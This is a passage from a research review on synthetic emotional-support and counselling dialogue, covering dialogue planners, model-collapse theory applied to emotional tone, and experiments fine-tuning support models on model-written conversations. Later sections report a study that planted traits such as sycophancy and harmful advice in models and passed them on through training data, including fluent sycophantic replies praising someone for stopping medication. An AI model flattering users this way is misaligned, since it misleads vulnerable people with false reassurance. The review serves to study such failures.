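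When asked in a survey afterwards what was wrong with the best and worst dialogues, they called both formulaic, in different ways. The winning dialogues, which came mostly from Graph2Counsel judging by the rankings, followed a predictable course from check-in to problem to intervention to homework. They relied on a few techniques, such as challenging a thought or encouraging self-compassion, even when others would have suited the client better. Their turns were too even in length, and no client rambled.

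The worst dialogues by average rank were nearly always MAGneT's. These dialogues repeated themes and phrases until they sounded robotic. They were also the only ones in which the psychologists said the counsellors validated too much or at the wrong moment, sometimes endorsing unhelpful behaviour. The psychologists added that these conversations could be overly agreeable. They praised the winning dialogues for validation that varied and fitted the client. The survey recorded general impressions and did not count how many dialogues had each fault.

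The graph probably makes the client's distress more specific. When GPT-4o checked the dialogues, it found 91% of the graph's processes in the client's words, including fears and habits that a short persona might leave out. But when Mandal and colleagues measured how much turns differed in meaning, the clients were no more varied than those in CACTUS (0.793 versus 0.800). The feelings also come from only six patients with anxiety and depression, which limits their range however many clients are invented. And a graph describes the client at one point in time, so it doesn't determine when the client becomes angry or whether relief lasts. Graph2Counsel may therefore broaden what clients are upset about while leaving the session's routine largely unchanged.

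### Sampling plans in proportion to reward

Plans can also lack variety, because a planner trained to find the plan with the highest reward will keep producing that plan or close variants of it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) addresses this with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each plan with a probability proportional to its reward.

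Suppose that only three plans are possible, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. A learner that seeks the highest reward ends up choosing the first almost every time. A GFlowNet should choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. In general, the probability of plan x should be

P(x) = R(x) / Z

where R(x) is the plan's reward and Z is the sum of all the rewards, here 10. Real conversations allow far too many plans to add up, so the network learns an estimate of Z as it trains. It builds a plan one move at a time, and P(x) is the product of the probabilities of those moves. Training reduces the error

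(log Z + log P(x) − log R(x))²

which is zero when Z times P(x) equals R(x). If the network chose the first plan 90% of the time, Z times P(x) would be 9 instead of 6, and training would make that plan less likely.

Proportional sampling preserves variety only if the reward scores different kinds of conversation fairly. Zhan and colleagues' MINT rewarded a reply for differing from the previous turn. Asthana and colleagues instead rewarded a whole plan for resembling any of several types of real conversation, and for using moves that often follow one another in real conversations. A language model then wrote the text. They applied this method to maths tutoring and to ESConv, and compared it with reward-maximizing training and with models that wrote whole conversations unaided.

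The plans for support chats followed human habits closely. On a measure of how far the transitions between moves differ from those in ESConv, the GFlowNet scored 0.015, compared with 0.108 for the reward-maximizing planner and 0.067 or 0.130 for the unaided models. The results for finished conversations were mixed:

| Planner | Text written by | Match with real chats | Coverage of their range | Outliers |
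|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.42 | 1% |
| Reward-maximizing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.12 | 10% |
| GFlowNet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 | 25% |
| None | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.43 | 0.06 | 12% |
| Reward-maximizing | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.27 | 0.06 | 28% |
| GFlowNet | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.29 | 0.22 | 41% |
| Real chats, for comparison | People | 0.96 | 0.96 | 5% |

A perfect score for match or coverage is 1, and an outlier is a conversation unusually far from any real one. The GFlowNet covered more of the human range than either alternative, but it also produced many more outliers. With Gemini, it improved coverage only modestly over no planner (0.50 versus 0.42) and matched real chats less well. The GFlowNet did much better in tutoring, where its coverage was nearly 0.6, compared with less than 0.2 for the reward-maximizing planner.

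For emotional tone, the main difficulty is that the plans give a supporter's turn any of ESConv's eight strategies but give every help-seeker turn the same label, which shows only that the help-seeker responds. None of the 30 features in the comparison describes what the help-seeker feels. The move statistics also come from the plans, and Asthana and colleagues didn't test whether the finished text followed them. A turn planned as self-disclosure could have become more validation without changing those statistics.

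This experiment varied the order and mix of the supporter's moves but did not measure any change in emotional range. A developer could also apply the sampling method to help-seekers, by labeling their emotions as Gong and colleagues did and rewarding plans that match the range of ways human distress unfolds, including cases that end without relief. The writing model might still soften a planned refusal or outburst, so the developer would need to check the finished text as well as the plan.

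## What model-collapse theory predicts about emotional tone

Model-collapse theory describes what happens when models are repeatedly trained on data written by earlier models. Its main result is that rare content disappears first, so after several rounds a dataset of synthetic conversations might contain no help-seekers who are jealous, bored or furious with their supporter. The random losses central to the theory don't shift tone in a consistent direction, so they don't explain why conversations would become more validating. That shift requires a generator model or a filter that favours validation.

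### How rare content disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which models lose rare content, from late collapse, in which their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. A 2023 version of the paper introduced the term "model collapse".

In model-collapse theory, collapse comes from three kinds of error that build up over successive rounds of training. The main one is sampling error. A finite dataset leaves out some rare content by chance, so the next model can't learn it. Limited capacity also causes errors. If the data form two separate clusters and a model can describe only one, much of its output will fall in the gap between them. A model that couldn't represent both rage and calm might similarly write a lot of mild irritation. Finally,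 the training procedure or objective can distort what a model learns, even from unlimited data.

To isolate sampling error, Shumailov and colleagues assume that every model perfectly copies the proportions in its training data, that it is trained only on the previous model's output, and that the dataset stays the same size. Even then, content that drops out of one dataset can never return, because no later model is trained on it. If the cycle runs long enough, only one kind of content remains.

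They also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. In each round, they split the original text into 64-token passages, had the latest model continue each one, and fine-tuned a model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to human text. Perplexity rose when they trained on model output, but only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round. Later models generally wrote more typical text, but occasionally produced passages that the first model would never have written. After nine rounds, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

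The output in this experiment got worse even though the original passages served as prompts in every round, much as the negative thoughts in PatternReframe served as seeds for CACTUS. Human seeds may therefore not be enough to preserve variety. The models also wrote with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of choosing at random, so the experiment combined random losses with a consistent bias towards typical text.

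### Drift in a set of 100 dialogues

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that 2% of the dialogues a model writes are angry throughout, and a developer trains the next model on 100 of its dialogues. The chance that none of the 100 is angry is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. If that happens, and the next model learns only from those 100, anger has gone for good.

Variety as a whole shrinks much more slowly. Let D be the probability that two dialogues picked at random have different tones. A formula from Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, implies that with n dialogues per round, the average value of D after m rounds is

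Dₘ = (1 − 1/n)ᵐ · D₀

With n = 100, each round removes an average of 1% of the remaining variety, and ten rounds remove about 10%. This result relies on the same assumptions as Shumailov and colleagues' simplest case.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a single rare item lasts under these conditions. If it occurs c times in the original data, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least

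1 − exp(−c · gₖ)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − exp(−g) of the one before, which gives g₁₀ ≈ 0.17. The important quantity is c, the number of times the item occurs, and not its share of the data. The table applies both formulas to ten rounds:

| Dialogues per round | Average variety lost | Chance that a tone with a 2% share has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6% | At most 71% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | At most 3% |
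| 10,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

In the first row, anger has probably disappeared, but average variety has fallen by less than a tenth. D depends mostly on the common tones, so a developer who tracked only an overall measure like D could easily miss the loss of a rare tone.

The other rows suggest that drift hardly matters for large datasets. CACTUS has 31,577 conversations, so a tone with a 2% share would occur more than 600 times. Suresh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, at least for simple models that learn their training data's proportions accurately.

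But a supporter's reply depends on the situation, and some situations are rare even in large datasets. Seddik and colleagues model a language model as a separate set of probabilities for each context, so n is the number of examples of that context. They point out that with many contexts, n would be fairly small and variety would disappear faster. In the three Chinese synthetic datasets that Qi and Inaba examined, clients resist at most once every 55 sessions. A developer with 10,000 such sessions would have at most about 180 examples of a supporter responding to resistance. Those responses could become uniform while the dataset as a whole still looked varied.

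Drift also has no preferred direction. Seddik and colleagues prove that an outcome's chance of being the last one left equals its share at the start. If half the original dialogues are validating, the process is equally likely to end with only validating dialogues or with none. The process would also be slow. With 100 dialogues per round, their lower bound implies that it would take an average of at least 100 rounds for one of the two tones to disappear.

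A dataset in which 90% of dialogues were validating would probably end up entirely validating, but only because validation was so common at the start. On average, drift would leave the original bias unchanged.

### When the originals stay in the training data

Developers don't normally delete their old data before training a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when each round's new data replaces the old data and when it is added to everything already collected. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models' error on test stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

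The larger dataset explains only part of the difference. In another test, the researchers replaced the data each time with a wholly synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been, and the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The expected error after r rounds is

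replacing: E = c · r

accumulating: E = c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/r²) ≤ c · π²/6

where c is the error of a model trained only on real data. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and about 1.55c with accumulation, and accumulation can never raise it above about 1.64c. The reason is that the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data. Its noise has 1/i of the influence it would have alone, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/i² as large.

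The proof assumes batches of equal size, more data points than inputs, the same set of inputs in every round, and new random noise that averages zero. The last assumption matters most for emotional tone, because if every batch is slightly too warm, the errors don't average zero and the proof doesn't cover them.

Variety can also be lost even when the average error stays low. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still differed in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce minor details such as glasses and accessories. Those minor details may be a better analogy for rare emotions than the average error. For example, a dataset could keep its main contrast, between distressed and relieved help-seekers, but lose sarcasm.

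The "real" data in the language experiment was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but the reassurance is limited because keeping the first dataset only helps later models stay close to that dataset. If the supporters in its conversations offer validation in every reply, accumulating data preserves the habit.

Developers may not be able to keep original counselling data. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, point out that privacy laws such as California's consumer privacy act can limit how long a company keeps personal information. They study a cycle in which developers discard the old data and train each new model on newly collected real data together with output from the previous model. Developers can still avoid collapse by giving the real data enough weight. When each round contains equal amounts of real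 and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Pooling the two, which gives each a weight of 0.5, is less accurate.

These results assume that every round has the same amount of data and that the new real data come from the same population as before. The second condition would be hard to meet in counselling. Clients who agree to share their sessions this year may differ from those who agreed last year, and neither group is likely to include many of the angriest clients.

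He and colleagues also argue that synthetic data can't contain more information than the real data they come from. This doesn't fully apply to dialogue. GPT-4o was also trained on a vast amount of human writing other than the seeds, so its conversations can contain emotions that the seeds lack.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in a model's average error on real data, which could mean any rise, a disastrous rise, or a rise without limit. Others define it as a loss of variety, in which rare content disappears, separate groups merge, or the spread shrinks to zero. The rest define it as the model inventing content with no counterpart in the real data, or as extra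 training data improving the model less than expected.

Researchers can therefore look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the models had avoided collapse because error had stopped rising.

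In their proof, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous one, and show that its spread shrinks to zero while its distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the growing distance comes from the curve's average, which wanders at random, and not from the lost spread. Similarly, a dataset's tone might become more uniform, and its average tone might also wander towards warmth or coldness, but one doesn't cause the other.

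Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that disastrous or endlessly rising error is unlikely in practice, because real data accumulate alongside synthetic data and developers keep improving the quality of both. They still expect models to lose some rare content, but don't know how much or how quickly. To their knowledge, nobody has worked out how accumulation affects any form of collapse other than average error. Accumulating data, the best-known defence against collapse, has therefore not been proven to prevent the loss of rare emotions.

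Their forecast is about pretraining, in which a model learns from much of the public internet, and fine-tuning on counselling data is different. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models on entirely synthetic data, which in that respect resembles replacement more than accumulation. But the models had already learned from a great deal of human text, and one round of fine-tuning doesn't erase what they learned.

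Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how long total collapse would take in Shumailov and colleagues' simplest case. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the dataset size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. With internet-scale data, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. Like the table above, this is reassuring about large datasets but less so about cases with only a few dozen examples.

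The least optimistic theory comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues' *Strong model collapse* (2024). In passages that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, it claims that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. By one of the standards it uses, any increase in error over training on real data alone counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula also predicts collapse by that standard, since an error of 1.55c is 55% higher than the error without synthetic data. The two positions are closer than they sound, because error can stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone.

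Seddik and colleagues reached an intermediate result for a mixed case, in which each model trains on a fixed set of real data and a batch from the latest model, while earlier synthetic batches are thrown away. They conclude that the synthetic batch should be considerably smaller than the real set. Counselling data have roughly the opposite ratio. The synthetic dataset CACTUS alone has more than 400 times as many sessions as RealCBT, the set of CBT sessions from public video.

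Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also warn that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and describe the damage as generally irreversible. These claims are too strong as a summary of the literature. They hold only under some definitions and assumptions, and a developer who still has the original data can use it to train a new model.

### A filter that slightly favours validation

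Selection works differently from drift. Imagine that half of a model's dialogues are validating and half are not, and that a developer's filter keeps validating ones 1.2 times as often as the others. The next model reproduces the filtered mixture exactly, and the developer applies the same filter to its output. There is no sampling error at all in this example. Each round multiplies the odds of a validating dialogue by 1.2, so the share after r rounds is

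p = 1.2ʳ / (1.2ʳ + 1)

It rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 71% after five and 86% after ten.

A preference of this size could easily go unnoticed. The CACTUS filter kept about 86% of its conversations. If half of them had been validating, a filter that kept 94% of those and 78% of the rest would also have kept 86% overall, while favouring validating conversations by a factor of 1.2. There is no evidence that the CACTUS filter did this, but a developer who looked only at the overall proportion couldn't rule it out.

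With drift instead of selection, a share of validating dialogues that starts at 50% still averages 50% over many runs after ten rounds. In any one run with 100 dialogues per round, the share typically moves by about 15 percentage points, as often down as up. With 10,000 dialogues per round, it typically moves by less than 2 points. A larger dataset therefore nearly eliminates drift, but it doesn't reduce selection, because the filter's bias doesn't depend on the number of dialogues.

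Keeping the originals does help with selection, but how much depends on their share of each training set. This table extends the example with original dialogues that are half validating and never pass through the filter:

| Training data in each round | Validating after ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Latest filtered output only | 86% | 100% |
| 90% latest filtered output, 10% originals | 73% | 77% |
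| Originals plus every filtered batch so far | 59% | Approaches 100%, very slowly |
| 50% latest filtered output, 50% originals | 54% | 54% |

Accumulation greatly slows the change but doesn't stop it, because the originals become a shrinking share of the data. Keeping them at a constant half of the data holds the tone close to where it started. Keeping them at 10%, the share that nearly preserved perplexity in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, would allow a large shift in tone.

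In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) make the same distinction mathematically. They treat repeated training as a random walk in which the amount of data determines the length of each step and the training method can bias the steps in one direction. For a broad class of statistical models trained only on the previous model's output, they show that error stays bounded if the datasets grow fast enough. In their simplest example, doubling the dataset every round makes the final error twice that of a model trained on the real data. When the training method is substantially biased, the datasets have to grow even faster.

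A filter for synthetic dialogue could favor a particular emotional tone because raters prefer model-written empathy, or because automatic judges give lower scores to brief listening replies.

The generator can also be biased without any filter. Xie and Hu explain that a low temperature, which makes probable choices more probable, removes rare content from a model's output. If a model chose the tone of a dialogue in one step, a temperature of 0.7 would reduce a tone with a 2% share to about 0.4% in a single round. Real models choose one token at a time, so the effect on tone is less predictable. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0 when they replaced the data. A low temperature favours whatever is already common, so it would exaggerate the main tone of a set of dialogues, whether that tone is validating or brisk and question-heavy.

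*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) gives a real example from machine translation. It describes earlier experiments in which systems translating "president" into French chose the masculine *président* over the feminine *présidente* disproportionately often. After repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Drift might have removed such a rare form anyway, but the systems were biased toward the masculine from the start.

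Both drift and selection can remove a rare tone, so its loss doesn't show which one caused it. In the filter example, selection would reduce a non-validating tone from 2% to about 0.3% in ten rounds. Repeating the whole cycle from the same originals would help separate the two causes, because drift should leave different tones in different runs, while a biased generator or filter should shift every run toward the same tones.

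Evidence from single rounds suggests that models share a bias. Gueorguieva and colleagues found the same sequence of empathy tactics in models from several companies, which would be unlikely if each had drifted to it independently. Gong and colleagues also found narrow trajectories in counselling corpora produced without any cycle of retraining, so model collapse in this sense can't be the main explanation for those.

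### What collapse studies have measured

None of these collapse studies measured emotional tone. Shumailov and colleagues used perplexity, and the theoretical papers calculate prediction error, spread or the survival of words. Vanmassenhove's examples of linguistic variety are grammatical forms, vocabulary and sentence structure. Xie and Hu recommend watching for fewer distinct phrases and worse performance on rare subjects, but neither check would reliably detect a repeated sequence of empathy tactics.

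Perplexity and average error are particularly poor at detecting the loss of a rare emotion. Suppose that 2% of human test dialogues are angry, and that an old model has a perplexity of 20 on all the dialogues, while a new model has 54 on the angry ones and 20 on the rest. If all the dialogues are the same length, overall perplexity rises only to about 20.4. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend measuring error on rare cases separately for this reason. For emotional dialogue, that would mean labelling a set of human conversations by tone and reporting the results for each tone.

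Gerstgrasser and colleagues print a handful of stories from a collapsing model. In one, written after eight rounds of replacement, the characters laugh together and then start "arguing until their mum upset". The grammar is broken, but the characters still have more than one feeling. Nobody counted how often that happens, and a handful of examples is too few to tell.

The theory also mostly concerns models that learn from their own earlier output, but a support model usually learns from a different company's model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs? (2025)* notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of deliberately training models on one another's data. If models trained this way all favoured the same sequence of empathy tactics, each would reinforce it in the others.

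## Experiments on training models with model-written conversation

Many teams have trained support models on synthetic dialogue, and a few have trained the same base model on human dialogue for comparison. They measured quality, wording or the choice of strategy, but not emotional range. There is better evidence about how single traits change over several rounds of training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted traits such as hopelessness in a model and trained later models on its output. The traits usually persisted or faded, but some grew steadily when each round of preference training built on the one before.

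### Human and synthetic training data compared

One fairly clean comparison comes from Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*. They fine-tuned three open models on ESConv, which people wrote, and separately on a mixture of ExTES and their own ServeForEmo, which are both synthetic. Each model then wrote the supporter's next turn in human conversations held back from ESConv. The table gives the number of different word pairs in the replies as a share of all word pairs:

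| Base model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on human dialogue | Fine-tuned on synthetic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.8% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.7% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.9% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

Training on human and synthetic data gave almost the same result. On most measures, the replies were also about equally close to what the human supporters had written, even though the models trained on ESConv had seen conversations from the same collection. Much of the gain over the untrained models may come from shorter replies, because the untrained models' replies were wordy and long texts repeat more word pairs.

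These scores are a poor measure of tone. Values above 90% are plausible within one reply but unlikely across a test set of about 130 conversations, so the researchers probably scored each reply separately and took the average. If so, a model could open every reply with "I'm sorry to hear that" without lowering its score. Ye and colleagues say fine-tuned support models overuse that phrase. They criticize fine-tuning in general, so stock phrases may not come only from synthetic data.

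People tend to prefer the models trained on synthetic conversations. Zheng and colleagues asked participants to discuss the same problem with several Llama models for at least ten turns each, and the participants preferred the one trained on ExTES to the one trained on ESConv. In the *SweetieChat* paper, Ye and colleagues had judges compare replies in 50 dialogues. The judges generally had a slight preference for a model trained on ServeForEmo over models trained on ESConv, ExTES and another synthetic dataset.

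*SocialSim* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success with SSConv, a set of 3,229 dialogues that GPT-4 wrote from posts on a Chinese advice site. In ratings of the datasets themselves, workers gave SSConv 2.79 out of 3 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for ExTES and 2.16 for ESConv. But Chen and colleagues had removed posts about suicide and other sensitive topics, and SSConv's supporters seldom talk about themselves. A chatbot trained on SSConv would have few examples of self-disclosure to learn from, and this would not lower any of these ratings.

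### Human data that a model has rewritten

In some comparisons of human and synthetic training data, a model has rewritten the human side, so they don't really compare the two. *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) started with 378 transcripts of coaching sessions for people caring for someone in palliative or hospice care. A small Mistral model condensed each page of transcript into one question and one answer. The coaches' answers average well over 200 words, which is longer than a coach would say at once. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic half of the dataset.

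Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on each half of the data and on both halves together. Two other language models then scored their answers to 200 questions on seven scales, including "Empathy & Validation". A model that validated everyone would score well on that scale, so it can't detect excessive validation.

Psych8k has the same problem, because GPT-4 rewrote the material from its 260 recordings of real counselling. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) uses it as the real-data baseline for SQPsychConv, and *MAGneT* (2025) compares Llama 3 8B trained on Psych8k, on CACTUS and on its own dialogues. *MAGneT* keeps all three versions of each client (positive, neutral and negative) together in either the training or the test data. But if GPT-4 gave the Psych8k counsellors its own manner, both papers compare one model-written tone with another. Mandal and colleagues trained the same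 Llama model on four datasets, including Graph2Counsel, all of them synthetic, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

In Qi's experiment, a model trained on human role-play learned to give short listening replies. This is the clearest sign that one round of training can change a model's manner.

To test fairly whether a model inherits a narrowed emotional tone from its training data, researchers could train one copy of a base model on a human corpus and another on a synthetic corpus of the same size, then have both talk to the same people. They could look for the differences Gong and colleagues found in synthetic support conversations, which have narrower trajectories and strategies and rarely include greetings, small talk or practical arrangements. A model trained on such conversations might leave these out too, and few quality scales would detect the omission.

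### Strategy bias in counselling models

*DiaCBT* comes closer to measuring a model's habits. The dataset has 540 synthetic CBT sessions, five for each of 108 cases, with labels for 14 counselling strategies. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on it and had the model counsel 140 clients played by GPT-4o. They report a "slight preference bias" in its choice of strategies, such as using psychoeducation (explaining how a problem works) less than the therapists in the transcripts they had collected.

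The paper doesn't give the size of this bias. It reports the bias in every model tested, including the Qwen model without fine-tuning, so training on synthetic dialogue may not have caused it.

Other habits did change with training:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Trained on DiaCBT | CACTUS model (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 6.7 | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| Questions per turn | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
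| In-depth questions per turn | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The DiaCBT model has the most questions in the paper's totals for whole conversations, but the CACTUS model has the most per turn, as calculated here from those totals. Only the first two columns share a base model. Between them, the average reply became about half as long and the share of turns with an in-depth question rose. This shows that one round of training on synthetic counselling can shift a supporter model's replies, in this case away from general advice and towards questioning.

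The simulated clients' positive feelings rose more with the DiaCBT model than with the untrained model (1.68 versus 1.11 on a mood questionnaire), but their negative feelings fell slightly less (1.02 versus 1.12). These scores are averages, and GPT-4o generated the clients' feelings, so the scores don't show whether clients reacted in more varied ways.

*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (2025) measures how far a model's choice of strategies departs from an ideal mix, using both ESConv, which is human-written, and ExTES, which is synthetic. Other work lacks such a comparison of human and synthetic data, but this one is hard to interpret because each dataset has its own strategy labels and test conversations, either of which could produce a higher score. A model could also match the ideal mix while sounding equally soothing in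 every strategy.

### Variety in the training data

If training on narrow data makes a model narrower, more varied synthetic data should help. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, using two tasks unrelated to emotional support, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. For each task, they generated training sets at seven levels of variety. They varied the question sets by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others, and the story sets by giving the generator model a longer or shorter list of topics. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two Llama models, ranging from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured their prediction error on human-written test data.

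Error fell as the generated data became more varied, but models trained on it always did worse than those trained on real data, even when the generated data was more varied than the real data. Longer topic lists also made the generated stories less like real ones. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the gap grew from 2.45 at the lowest level of variety to 3.02 at the highest. When Zhu and colleagues mixed generated and real data, moderately varied text helped if real examples were scarce, while highly varied text did harm.

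This is a useful warning for anyone who plans to add variety with more scenarios or personas, since a dataset can become more varied without becoming more like human text. It isn't evidence about tone, because Zhu and colleagues measured variety by counting different five-word sequences and tested how well the models predicted human text. They didn't test how varied the models' own writing was.

Cabrera Lozoya, Hernández Lúa and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Empathy*, did use synthetic therapy, but to train models that detect empathy. Their detectors read a client's message and the therapist's reply, then rate three things as absent, weak or strong: emotional reactions such as warmth, interpretations of what the client feels, and explorations of what the client hasn't said. The original training data were 3,081 exchanges from Reddit, and the test data were 579 exchanges from real counselling.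 F1, the score in this table, combines how many cases a detector finds with how often it is right:

| Type of empathy | Reddit only | Reddit plus 420 synthetic exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Interpretations | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Explorations | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The added exchanges contained equal numbers of absent, weak and strong examples, whereas only 178 of the Reddit exchanges had weak interpretations. Better balance may therefore explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because the score for interpretations also rose from 0.32 to 0.43 when the researchers replaced half the Reddit data and kept the original proportions. The other two scores barely changed.

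Synthetic therapy conversations evidently contain enough realistic empathy to train a detector to recognize it. A model trained to write replies also learns how often each kind of reply occurs. A dataset with 500 warm replies and five blunt ones might train a detector to tell them apart, but a support model trained on the same data would almost never be blunt.

### Planting a trait and passing it on

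Roe and colleagues studied seven traits: a mystical and emotionally effusive manner ("bliss"), hopelessness, sycophancy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), cynicism about human nature, harmful advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA shares. Several of these are emotional tones, and sycophancy resembles validation without judgement.

The supervised version of the experiment works as follows:

1. A language model writes a small set of examples that show the trait. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on them produces the seed model.
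2. The seed model answers a set of open-ended requests for advice about work, health and everyday dilemmas.
3. The researchers take a fresh copy of the original model and fine-tune it on those answers.
4. The new model answers requests in its turn, another fresh copy learns from its answers, and so on.

Because every round starts from the original model, the trait can pass from one round to the next only through the text. Roe and colleagues also ran a version in which base models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, as a small-scale imitation of pretraining on web pages that contain model-written text.

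To score a model, the researchers asked it 12 questions per trait, such as "I am feeling lonely. How can I make friends?" GPT-4o mini then rated each answer from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait, and separately for coherence. Instead of taking the most likely rating, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability GPT-4o mini gave each one. If it gave 70 a 60% probability and 80 a 40% probability, the score would be 74.

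Write s(Mⱼ) for the average score of the model in round j. The change since the seed model is

Δⱼ = s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed)

and a run counts as amplified if Δⱼ reaches at least 15 points in any round from the fourth onwards. Roe and colleagues chose 15 so that random variation in the judge's scores wouldn't count. The rule is generous in one way, because a trait that jumped in round four and then vanished would qualify. It is strict in another, because a seed model that already scored above 85 has no room to qualify.

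The outcome depended mainly on the kind of training and on where each round started:

| Training method | Each round starts from | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | Original model | 70 billion parameters | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Training on documents | Original model | 32 billion | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
| Training on documents | Previous model | 4 billion | No clear amplification |
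| DPO | Previous model | 4 billion | Bliss and lucky amplified reliably |
| DPO | Original model | 4 billion | Almost no amplification |

### When imitation strengthens a trait

In the supervised runs, a trait grew only with particular amounts of data. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. Bliss stayed roughly constant with larger batches of 250 or 1,000 answers, and lasted for at least 20 rounds given enough seed examples.

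Random drift would produce this pattern. Synthetic support datasets usually contain thousands of conversations, so they are closer to the stable case. That stability is useful only if the starting tone is acceptable.

The document runs gave similar results. Of the 12 that amplified a trait, five amplified bliss, five the NVIDIA trait and two harmful advice. In the examples that Roe and colleagues examined most closely, the trait grew with 30 documents per round and held steady or faded with 50 or more.

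They then tried to repeat some of the supervised cases. In half of the attempts they kept the seed model and changed only the later random choices, and in the other half they also retrained the seed model:

| Trait | Amplified again, same seed model | Amplified again, seed model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, rounds starting from the previous model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
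| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification is brittle. The last column overstates this brittleness for hopelessness and sycophancy, because many retrained seed models never acquired the trait. Fourteen seed examples barely produced hopelessness, 16 produced it moderately and 18 strongly, so a slightly unlucky retraining left nothing to amplify. In most attempts with a seed model that did have the trait, hopelessness grew again. Amplification of a trait already present may therefore be less brittle than the overall figure of one in 170 suggests.

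The writing usually got worse as an emotional tone grew stronger. Models with an amplified lucky tone eventually produced rows of emojis, and those with an amplified hopeless tone repeated "I'm sorry" or the user's own question. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard because nobody would deploy such a model.

Sycophancy was the exception because its amplified replies stayed fluent. They used stock phrases such as "that's incredibly brave" even when someone had stopped taking medication or wanted to replace surgery with essential oils. This failure was uncommon, but in a support model it would be the more dangerous one because it reads like kindness.

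### Preference training that builds on itself

For each pair of replies, DPO training reduces

loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen reference copy. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the reference copy does. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

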